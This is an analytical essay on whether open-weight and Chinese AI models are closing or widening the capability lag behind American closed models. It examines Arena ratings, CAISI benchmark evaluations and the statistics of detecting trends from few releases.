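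Forecasters can also look for convergence by comparing rates of progress. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found that they doubled every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. At the closed models' rate, that is 0.8 of a doubling, so the closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long (2^0.8). The open-weight models gain 0.075 of a doubling on the closed ones each month (1/3.9 − 1/5.5). If both rates continued, they would catch up in a little under 11 months (0.8/0.075).

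An earlier extrapolation shows why that "if" matters. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's count. Raschka uses a different index, so this is an imperfect test of the prediction, but the lag was clearly not close to zero. Dborin had not believed the extrapolation. Over 18 separate benchmarks the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months, and much of the apparent convergence came from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two.

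Coding is still a very important skill, and a fall of more than a year in the gap is too large to dismiss. The evidence for convergence is much better for coding than for AI capabilities in general.

### Percentages on the Arena leaderboard

Stanford HAI's annual review of AI, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), makes the stronger claim that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026, the best American model on Arena's text leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI reports this as a lead of 2.7%.

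A percentage of such a rating means very little. Arena's ratings, like CAISI's ability scale, follow the Elo system of chess, so only differences matter:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

The difference is 39 points, so the formula gives the American model an expected win rate of about 56%. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the models would have 2,503 and 2,464. The expected win rate would stay the same, but the lead would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would be 8.4%. The percentage lead depends on where the scale happens to start, so a 2.7% lead doesn't mean that the Chinese model is 97.3% as capable.

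The same problem explains a small discrepancy in the review, which puts the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model at 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Both percentages come from the same 49-point gap, divided by the leader's rating in the first and the follower's rating in the second.

| Comparison | Date | Lead in points | Lead in percent | Expected win rate of the leader |
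|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open-weight | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed over open-weight | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Closed over open-weight | March 2026 | 49 | 3.3% | 57% |
| American over Chinese | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| American over Chinese | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

Stanford HAI describes the 39-point gap as effectively closed and the 49-point gap as having "reopened", although a 10-point difference changes the expected win rate by little more than one percentage point. The descriptions differ mainly because they use different dates for comparison. The 39-point American lead is small compared with 2023, and the closed models' 49-point lead is large compared with August 2024. Both leads nearly vanished and then grew again by March 2026. The Arena ratings support convergence from 2023 to early 2025, but not over the following year.

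For many users, a win rate of 56% is near equality, but the follower can still be months behind. The top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. Dividing the gap by this rate (L = G/s) gives a lag of roughly five months for a gap of 39 points and six and a half months for a gap of 49. These rough estimates agree well with the lags that Epoch AI found by other means. Arena voters can also prefer an answer for its style, and many ordinary questions are too easy to separate two very capable models.

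### Why followers might be gaining ground

People who think the gap is closing usually cite faster releases, distillation (training on the leaders' outputs) and published research. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) describes a Bloomberg analysis in which Chinese companies were releasing advanced models faster. Faster releases lower the average lag even if each new model arrives as far behind as the last one. If the followers' best model is replaced every 60 days instead of every 90, the average lag falls by 15 days. Distillation saves followers much of the expensive work of training, as a speaker explains in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Followers also learn from published research which methods to try. According to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing work on giving models more time to reason by the middle of 2024, so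 DeepSeek did not have to start from scratch when o1-preview appeared. Open release may help too, because outside developers test and improve the models, as the technology specialist Alvin Graylin says in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026).

People disagree about how much of Kimi K3's success came from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, said that distillation could not explain its performance, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution took the model as proof that Chinese capabilities were real, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. This matters for the forecast because a developer with strong research of its own could overtake the leaders, while one that depends on their outputs has to wait for them. scaling01 suggests another explanation, that American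 companies were holding back their best models because of legal uncertainty over cyber and weapons risks. If so, some of the convergence in July 2026 appeared only because the public could not yet see those models.

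## The view that the gap is widening

Two and a half months before Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a US government chart had suggested that the gap was widening. On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) published an evaluation that put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, although it was the most capable Chinese model the agency had tested. The chart had a trend line for each country, and the lines diverged. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, and The Decoder both interpreted the chart this way.

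### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. It chose the benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. It also kept two of them out of public view so that developers could not train on the questions. One was the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

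| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 71% | 39 |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 78% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 81% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 79% | 5 |
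| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 |

For the chart, CAISI combined results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models into one ability score per model, giving each of the five fields equal weight. V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a 95% margin of just under 30 points.

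A 400-point lead on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiplies them by about 14. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance. On a harder task that V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have about a 60% chance.

The difference looks smaller on a whole benchmark. The scores of 71% and 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking puzzles, represent only about a fivefold difference in the odds of success. A benchmark contains some tasks that both models find easy and others that neither can solve, which makes the overall difference smaller than the one the scale describes for a single task.

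V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025, hence the lag of eight months. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier had risen by about 54 points a month since GPT-5's release. At that pace, the odds of solving a given task grow tenfold in seven and a half months.

### What diverging lines imply

CAISI fitted each line by least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances from the points. The points were each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from the same country. Suppose the American line rises by s₁ points a month and the Chinese line by s₂. Then every month

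the score gap grows by s₁ − s₂ points

the lag grows by 1 − s₂/s₁ months

If Chinese models improved at 80% of the American rate, the lag would grow by a fifth of a month each month, or 2.4 months a year. If both improved at the same steady rate, neither the score gap nor the lag would change.

Yet CAISI wrote that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one "by roughly 8 months", which describes a steady lag, not a growing one. That sentence and the chart could both be right if American progress had sped up. If a leader gains 30 points a month in one year and 50 a month in the next, and a follower repeats every step eight months later, the score gap grows from 240 points to 400 while the lag stays at eight months. Straight lines fitted to the two records would still diverge, because the follower spends more of the period improving at the slower rate. So the chart is better evidence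 for a widening score gap than for a widening lag.

### CAISI's results before and after May

A growing lag should show up in CAISI's evaluations of successive Chinese models.

| Chinese model | Released | CAISI's comparison with American models | Overall lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | Behind the best American model on almost every benchmark | Not given |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks | Not given |
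| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Similar to GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | About 6 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well below the newest models on cyber tasks | Not given |

The series began in September 2025, when CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's V3.1. In December, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking a modest improvement on V3.1. Both models scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, but on CVE-Bench, another cyber test, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50% and V3.1 scored 37%. GPT-5 scored 74% on Cybench and 66% on CVE-Bench.

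These early results fit the widening view, since the newer Chinese model was only modestly better than the older one. But the two models came out less than three months apart, and the results don't provide a starting lag. Kimi K2 Thinking was still below Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks when Opus 4 was more than five months old, so Kimi's lag in those fields was more than five months, but it could have been six or ten. Without knowing the starting lag, nobody can tell whether V4 Pro's eight-month lag was an increase.

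The next evaluation was evidence against a widening gap. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to a model released 187 days earlier, which put the overall lag at about six months, down from eight. The lag in cyber was only four months.

Part of that improvement may come from a change in the tests. The 15 benchmarks behind the July chart no longer included ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had trailed badly. CAISI published scores for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on eight benchmarks. The two models were within about two percentage points of each other on seven of them, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. GLM-5.2 did clearly better only on the hacking puzzles, with 39% against 32%. A small improvement and a changed set of benchmarks can therefore take two months off the lag. The May figure is less reliable for the same reason, so a forecaster should treat eight and six months as rough estimates of a similar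 lag.

The score gap remained large. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, the two models scored 57% and 21%, respectively.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on cyber tasks only. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious result in that test is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20.

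The two institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network that AISI had used for its earlier study. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it in six and seven out of ten.

CAISI also placed Kimi K3 on its chart of overall cyber ability, but that point deserves little weight. It rests on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and a wider range of cyber skills. ExploitBench covers only writing exploits for one browser engine, so a model that is weak at that would look weak at cyber tasks in general. The point therefore has a wider margin of error, and neither institute used it to estimate a lag. The Decoder judged in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a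 wide margin* that the results fit AISI's earlier estimate of four to seven months.

Then Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported the company's own ExploitBench score as 54.4%, against 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. In Z.ai's timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 finished 181 and 247. The American model's lead therefore grew from 76 tasks to 117 with the extra four hours.

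Even so, 54.4% is far above the 24% that GLM-5.2 scored in July, and close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, a model from April. The comparison is rough because different testers produced these figures. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 September and, according to Fasano and colleagues, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Such a quick recovery in the field where V4 Pro had looked weakest would be surprising if the followers had been falling further behind since May.

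### The dispute over the May chart

Brand and Lambert trace the large difference in V4 Pro's overall score to three of the nine benchmarks, those at the top of the table above. They object to each one. Outsiders cannot inspect PortBench. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest with its statistical model. CAISI also scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

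CAISI's weights make the complaint more serious. Of the nine benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond was the only one for cyber, ARC-AGI-2 was the only one for abstract reasoning, and PortBench was one of two for software engineering. If each field gets a fifth of the weight in V4 Pro's score, these three benchmarks together get half.

CAISI's earlier results support the suspicion that V4 Pro only matched GPT-5 overall because of a few tests. In the table published with its Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, CAISI gave GPT-5 63% on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% on GPQA and 92% on each of two mathematics tests. V4 Pro scored 3 to 11 points higher on all four, so it apparently came out level with GPT-5 only because it did worse on other tests, though CAISI may have changed its settings between the two evaluations.

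A good reply is that most of the other tests were too easy to show a difference. Both models scored at least 96% on all three mathematics tests. Developers also have the least chance to prepare for the private tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found V4 Pro about level with models only two months old. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports that DeepSeek itself was more modest, writing that V4 trailed the frontier by three to six months. The reply does not explain the gaps of only 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 5 on FrontierScience, where scores could still rise.

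Brand and Lambert also object to how CAISI runs coding tasks. CAISI gives each model a command line, a simple loop and a fixed token budget, rather than a full coding tool such as Claude Code, the kind of software in which developers now train their models. Giving every model the same setup makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the setup may hold back some models more than others, and nobody has shown which side it hurts more.

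A separate weakness concerns the Chinese trend line. The score tables in CAISI's evaluations up to May 2026 contain only five Chinese models: DeepSeek's R1, its May 2025 update, V3.1, Kimi K2 Thinking and V4 Pro. In a least-squares fit, a change in the last model's score changes the slope by

change in slope = change in score × (t − t̄) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t is the last model's release date, t̄ is the average date and the sum runs over all the models. If those five models alone fixed the line, adding 100 points to V4 Pro's score would make it steeper by about 6 points a month. With the American frontier rising by roughly 54 points a month, this would cut the projected growth of the lag by 1.4 months a year. A hundred points is only half the distance between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, and the choice of benchmarks could plausibly shift a score that much.

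CAISI drew shaded bands around the lines in its July chart and explained that it rejects, at the 95% level, any straight trend that leaves the band at any point. The bands help a reader judge each line separately, but testing for widening requires a margin of error for the difference between the two slopes, which CAISI has not published.

The evidence that CAISI's estimate of the lag is biased is weak, although The Decoder wrote that the agency "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and its announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That is a reason to check the agency's work, but it has also published results favorable to China. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and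 two months later it reported a shorter lag for GLM-5.2. Its eight-month estimate is also close to the seven-month average lag between the two countries that Epoch AI found using different tests.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is widening. Brand and Lambert point out that on the ECI, the gap between open-weight and closed models has stayed between about three and seven months since R1. CAISI's trend lines diverge over the same period, so the conclusion depends heavily on which trend line is representative. Both writers consider the benchmarks imperfect, but Brand thinks the best open-weight models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

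### Evidence from other trend lines

scaling01's analysis of Kimi K3 gives the widening view some support from outside government. It separates the backward-looking gap, which is the lag as forecasters usually measure it, from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. On two straight lines, the forward-looking gap is the score gap divided by the follower's speed instead of the leader's, so the two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate.

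scaling01 put the backward-looking gap between the two countries' ECI trend lines at 6.1 months. The Chinese line would not reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 until March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced that model, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. The lines never crossed.

The longer figure starts from one exceptional model, Mythos Preview, rather than from the American trend line, so it doesn't prove that China is slower. Anthropic's scores rose by 25 ECI points a year with that model included and by 18.1 without it. Z.ai's rose by 16.2, faster than OpenAI's 14.3. Excluding Mythos Preview, whose ECI score scaling01 had to estimate, reduces Anthropic's advantage over Z.ai from almost 9 points a year to about 2. On the Intelligence Index, the same method projects that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027.

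Some Chinese developers also worry about falling behind. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, told a meeting in Beijing that the gap "may be widening", Egypt Independent reported. One likely reason is that leading American companies can have ten times as much computing power as their Chinese and open-weight competitors, according to Epoch AI. Z.ai then produced GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model, though GLM-5.3 had much more training on top of it.

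In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Lambert finds it odd that American companies have such a large lead in resources but "can't seem to pull away in capabilities". He suspects that their lead is larger than public releases show. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months, and he considers it very likely that both have far better models in-house. If American companies held each model back two months longer, the lag between public models would eventually fall by two months, even if the followers had not improved any faster.

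## Whether a few months of data can show a direction

Each of the three views bases its direction on a short run of releases. AISI compared two new open-weight models with those of 2025, Cloutier and colleagues had three catch-up times, and CAISI's score tables contained only five Chinese models when it published its diverging trend lines. Whether such a run can show a trend depends on how many releases it includes, how long it spans and how much the lags vary.

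### Releases, not days

Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026 comes from 148 daily lags, but on most days the lag was just the previous day's plus one, as the sawtooth pattern requires. Forecasters learn something new about the followers only when a better one comes out, and Epoch AI's table shows very few such releases. Kimi K2.5 set an open-weight record on 27 January and Kimi K2.6 set another on 20 April. GLM-5.1 may have set one on 7 April, although the table doesn't show whether its weights are open. The 148 lags therefore reflect only two or three new releases, plus DeepSeek-V3.2, which had led since December.

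Calculating the lag every hour would give 3,552 values. A formula that treated them as independent would give an error almost five times smaller than for the daily values, even though nobody had released another model.

Leading releases are rare. Only 23 of the 324 open models that yaroslavvb tracked beat every open model before them, about one every six to eight weeks since 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, an early attempt to measure the trend on a single benchmark, warned that it had to extrapolate from "very little data".

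### How uncertain a slope is

Suppose the lag at release follows a straight line plus some scatter:

lag = a + b × t + e

Here t is the release date in months, b is the trend in months of lag per month, and e is the random part, with standard deviation σ. Least squares estimates the trend as

estimated b = Σ(t − t̄) × lag / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date. Putting the first formula into the second shows that the estimate equals the true b plus an error:

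error = Σ(t − t̄) × e / Σ(t − t̄)²

If the random parts are independent, the top of this fraction has variance σ² × Σ(t − t̄)². Dividing by the square of the bottom leaves σ² / Σ(t − t̄)², and the square root is the standard error of the slope:

standard error = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

With five releases a month apart and a scatter of 1.5 months in the lag, the standard error of the slope is 1.5/√10, or 0.47 months of lag per month. The 10 is the sum of the squares of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the releases' distances in months from their average date. The standard error equals 5.7 months per year, and the 95% margin is about twice as large. Even if the fitted line were flat, a forecaster could not rule out that a four-month lag would vanish or double within five months.

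With 24 monthly releases, the squares add up to 1,150 and the standard error of the slope falls to 0.044. Nearly five times as many releases make the slope almost eleven times as precise, because they also cover a longer period.

| Monthly releases | Standard error (months per month) | 95% margin (months per year) | Chance of detecting a lag that shrinks by 3 months a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | ±11 | 8% |
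| 12 | 0.13 | ±3 | 51% |
| 24 | 0.044 | ±1 | over 99% |

The last column shows the statistical power of the usual test at the 5% level. After five releases, the test would miss a trend of three months a year more than nine times out of ten.

These figures are optimistic in several ways. Leading open-weight models have come out less often than once a month. The calculation also treats σ as known, and the margin widens to about ±18 months a year if a forecaster has to estimate σ from the same five lags. The assumed scatter of 1.5 months is reasonable for recent releases, since the four overall leaders in Raschka's series have a scatter of about one month. It may be too low for longer periods, since Epoch AI's lags between China and the United States ranged from 4 to 14 months. Doubling σ doubles every margin in the table. The formula also assumes a straight-line trend and independent lags.

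### Five releases on the ECI

We can try the formula on five of the models that have led the open-weight field on the ECI, listed here with their lags at release on the strict count.

| Open-weight model | Released | Lag at release | Closed model that starts the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May version) | 28 May 2025 | 162 days | o1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 July 2025 | 100 days | o3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 229 days | o3 |
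| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 173 days | GPT-5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 153 days | Gemini 3 Pro |

The best-fitting line has the lag growing by 1.3 months a year, with a standard error of 2.3. Allowing for the small sample, the 95% range runs from a lag that shrinks by 6 months a year to one that grows by more than 8. This estimate is still more precise than the one in the example of five monthly releases, because these five span eleven months and their squared distances from the average date add up to 77, not 10. When there are few releases, the length of the period affects precision more than the number of releases does.

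One model whose classification is in doubt can change the result considerably. If GLM-5.1 counts as open-weight, its lag of 243 days raises the slope from 1.3 to 2.3 months a year. That lag depends on a very small difference in scores. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00, so its lag is measured from GPT-5's release in August 2025. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, its lag would have been 182 days, measured from GPT-5 Pro's release in October.

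### Weighing two forecasts against each other

Forecasters often want to know which of two forecasts the data favor, for example a constant lag or one that closes by three months a year. The likelihood ratio answers this. It is the probability of the observed lags under one forecast divided by their probability under the other. If each forecast may choose whatever starting level fits best, and the scatter is normal (bell-shaped), the typical support for the true forecast is

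support = exp( d² × Σ(t − t̄)² / (2σ²) )

where d is the difference between the two slopes. Three months a year is 0.25 months per month, so five monthly releases give

exp( 0.25² × 10 / (2 × 1.5²) ) = exp(0.139) = 1.15

The five releases typically favor the true forecast by only 1.15 to 1. Someone who at first thought the two forecasts equally likely would go from 50% to 53% confidence in the true one. In about four cases out of ten, scatter would make the releases favor the wrong forecast.

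After twelve releases, the sum of squares is 143 and the typical support is about 7 to 1, which would move the same person from 50% to 88%. The data would still favor the wrong answer about one time in six. For 24 releases the formula gives several million to one, but that figure isn't literally believable, because by then the chance that the index is misleading or that the trend isn't a straight line would matter far more than the scatter.

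On the five ECI releases, with the same scatter of 1.5 months, a constant lag fits about 7 times as well as one that closes by three months a year. That is moderate evidence against rapid convergence on this index between May 2025 and April 2026. But the constant lag fits only 1.2 times as well as one that widens by three months a year, and when GLM-5.1 is added, the widening lag fits twice as well as the constant one.

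### When successive lags resemble each other

The calculations so far treat releases as independent. They ignore autocorrelation, where one lag is related to the next, which a lasting chip shortage could cause. They also ignore shared reference points. The lags of Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 are both measured from o3's release, so an error in o3's score could shift both. Either problem can produce a run of long or short lags that looks like a trend.

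Environmental scientists have dealt with this problem for decades. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, worked out how many years of monthly data someone needs to detect a trend:

years = [ (3.3 × σ / trend per year) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) ]^(2/3)

Here φ is the correlation between one month's deviation from the trend and the next month's. A trend counts as detected when its estimate is at least twice its standard error. The 3.3 is there because the true trend has to be about 3.3 standard errors for this to happen 90% of the time. The power of two-thirds is there because the standard error is inversely proportional to the length of the record raised to the power 3/2.

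Applied to monthly releases with a scatter of 1.5 months, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Change in the lag per year | Independent lags (φ = 0) | Autocorrelated lags (φ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 3 months | 1.4 years | 2.0 years |
| 1 month | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| Half a month | 4.6 years | 6.6 years |

A few months of data are therefore enough only for very large trends. Autocorrelation of 0.5 lengthens the time needed to detect each trend by 44%. A forecaster who ignores it and treats the observations as independent would understate the slope's standard error by a factor of 1.73 and could easily mistake a run of long lags for a significant trend.

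φ is probably low for AI lags, but it is hard to estimate accurately from a short record. Weatherhead and colleagues give the example of an ozone station at Tateno, where the formula gave a detection time of 13.6 years. If φ were estimated from only two years of monthly data, the 95% range for the detection time would be 9 to 20 years.

Forecasters can detect a trend sooner by reducing the scatter in their data. Halving the scatter shortens the detection time by 37%. Weatherhead and colleagues estimated that the same trend of 5% per decade in ultraviolet radiation would take 15 to 24 years to detect at 14 American stations, depending on how noisy and autocorrelated each station's record was. AI forecasters can reduce scatter by testing each leading model on more benchmarks before calculating its lag, and by using the same rule for every model.

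### Why finding no trend does not show stability

A test that finds no significant trend may have lacked the statistical power to detect one. After five monthly releases, a test is expected to find no significant trend whether the lag is constant or is closing or widening by three months a year. Such a result is therefore weak evidence that the gap is stable.

To show that a gap is stable, a forecaster needs an equivalence test, which checks whether any trend is small enough to ignore. Before looking at the data, the forecaster has to decide how much drift would be negligible, for instance one month a year in either direction. Otherwise they could pick a margin that the data happen to meet. They then fit the slope and calculate its 90% interval, and the gap counts as stable only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. Forecasters usually use a 90% interval because the procedure combines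 two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a fall faster than the margin and one to rule out a rise faster than it.

With a scatter of 1.5 months, it takes at least 24 or so monthly releases to bound the drift within one month a year. The 90% interval is ±9.4 months a year after five releases and ±2.5 after twelve, so a year of data would be too little even if the fitted line were perfectly flat. After 24 releases the 90% interval is ±0.87, which is within the limit, but the stricter 95% interval is ±1.04, just outside it.

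Even with 24 monthly releases, a constant lag would pass the test only about one time in five, because the estimated slope would have to be within 0.13 months per year of zero. For an 80% chance of passing, a forecaster would need 33 releases. If leading releases came every seven weeks instead of every month, about 16 could replace the 24, but collecting them would still take two years.

The five ECI releases are far from meeting this standard, since the 90% interval for their trend runs from −4 to almost +7 months a year. They are consistent with a constant lag, but also with trends that would lead to very different lags by the end of 2027. The longest series, the 23 releases on the Intelligence Index, has nearly enough models, but its lags range from 2.2 to 9.8 months and its oldest scores are the least reliable.

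### Epoch's move from three months to four

Epoch AI's estimate rose from three months for 2023–2025 to four months for early 2026, but the increase was probably smaller before rounding. The first figure was 3.5 months unrounded, and the second could be anything from 3.5 to 4.5, so the difference is between zero and one month.

The first estimate is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months implies a standard error of about 1.3 months. Even if the later figure were exact, the lag would have had to change by about 2.5 months for the change to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

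Comparing the score gaps requires accounting for the uncertainty in both averages. The earlier average of 7 points has an interval of 0 to 14, so its position at the lower end of the later interval, 7 to 11, doesn't show that the gap has almost certainly grown. The difference between the averages is 1 point, with a combined standard error of about 4.4 points.

The first window covers 34 months, in which the lag fell from 14 months to zero and rose again, while the second covers only five months and two or three new open-weight leaders. With a scatter of 1.5 months, the average of three releases has a 95% margin of about ±1.7 months, so the average in a different five-month window could easily have been three or five months with no change in the underlying lag.

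The lag differs more between Epoch's criteria than between the periods. For early 2026, the strict criterion gives a lag two months longer than the lenient one, and that difference is at least twice the change between periods that is supposed to show the gap widening.

Epoch AI also changed its averaging method between the two estimates. Weatherhead and colleagues studied a similar problem, in which a station replaces an instrument and the readings jump by an unknown amount. A replacement halfway through the record doubles the standard error of the slope and lengthens the detection time by roughly half. Epoch's case is worse because it has only two averages, each from a different method, so a change of method would look identical to a change in the gap. The remedy for instruments is to run the old and new ones side by side for a while. Epoch could do the equivalent by calculating the averages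 for both periods with both methods.

The move from three to four months is therefore not evidence that the lag is widening, but it doesn't show that the lag is stable either. If the lag did grow by half a month over the 21 months between the middles of the two windows, it drifted by 0.3 months a year. A drift that slow would take many years to detect.

### Starting dates and repeated looks

With a short record, the analyst's choice of starting point can also reverse the trend. On the five ECI releases, the lag rises by 2.3 months a year if the line runs from Qwen3-235B in July 2025 to Kimi K2.6, but falls by 6.2 months a year if it starts with DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025 and ends at the same model. The slopes differ because the first line starts at the shortest lag and the second at the longest.

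Different starting dates and benchmarks may also help explain why yaroslavvb found a lag that has shrunk since December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* found one that has grown since January 2025. Forecasters will probably find a shrinking lag if they measure from a peak and a growing one if they measure from a trough. The ordinary standard error doesn't allow for this, because it is calculated as if the starting date were chosen independently of the data.

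Choosing a period in advance solves the problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares how AI companies define a dangerous acceleration of AI research, gives another reason to fix the baseline. If the baseline keeps moving forward, a steady acceleration raises it too, and the analysis may never detect a break in the trend despite a large cumulative change. Some public bodies also set a minimum length for the data. The Government of Western Australia's *Calculating trends in nutrient data* (2023) requires five consecutive years of data before testing a site's water quality for a trend, and uses its significance test only if successive readings are uncorrelated.

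Testing again after every release creates a similar problem. When there is no trend, each test at the 5% level still has a 5% chance of finding one. Twelve independent tests would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^12). Repeated tests on a growing record are not independent, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Forecasters can guard against this by deciding the number of tests in advance and dividing the 5% among them. With five planned tests, each would use the 1% level.

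*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* shows that detecting an acceleration quickly can come with frequent false alarms. It simulated AI models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled, then fitted two straight lines to the data, using a computer to choose the date of the break between them. Under moderate noise, this method detected the doubling within two or three months. But on simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

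An alarm with that error rate is weak evidence of an acceleration. Even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one (1/0.38). Someone who had put the chance of an acceleration at 10% should then raise it to about 23%. The paper recommends the method only for flagging possible changes for further study, and suggests that sequential testing, a family of methods designed for repeated looks at the data, could reduce the false alarms.

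Longer records can show a change much more convincingly. In real data, the same method found that frontier progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the doubling it was set to flag. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later found a similar 90% acceleration in April 2024 on the ECI by comparing two years of progress with the two years before. That result concerns the speed of the frontier, not the gap, but it shows how much data it can take to establish a change of trend convincingly, even when the rate nearly doubles.

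### The "pause" in global warming

Climate scientists had a similar argument about global temperatures. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reported that the warming trend from 1998 to 2012, often called a "pause" or "hiatus", was only a third to a half of the trend from 1951 to 2012, according to IEAGHG's *Has Global Warming Slowed Over the Last Decade or Not* (2017). The period started with an unusually hot year because of a strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific Ocean, and a trend line that starts at a peak tends to be too flat.

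Risbey (2018) notes that more than two hundred articles discussed the warming pause, most of them by comparing a short-term trend with some other period. Many tried to explain the pause, but few tested whether the trend had really changed, as one of the scientists who ran such a test complained in Eco-Business' *Warming slowdown dismissed by top scientist*. People debating AI gaps could make the same mistake. Distillation can explain a steady or closing lag, and a chip shortage can explain a widening one, but a plausible explanation doesn't show that the trend exists.

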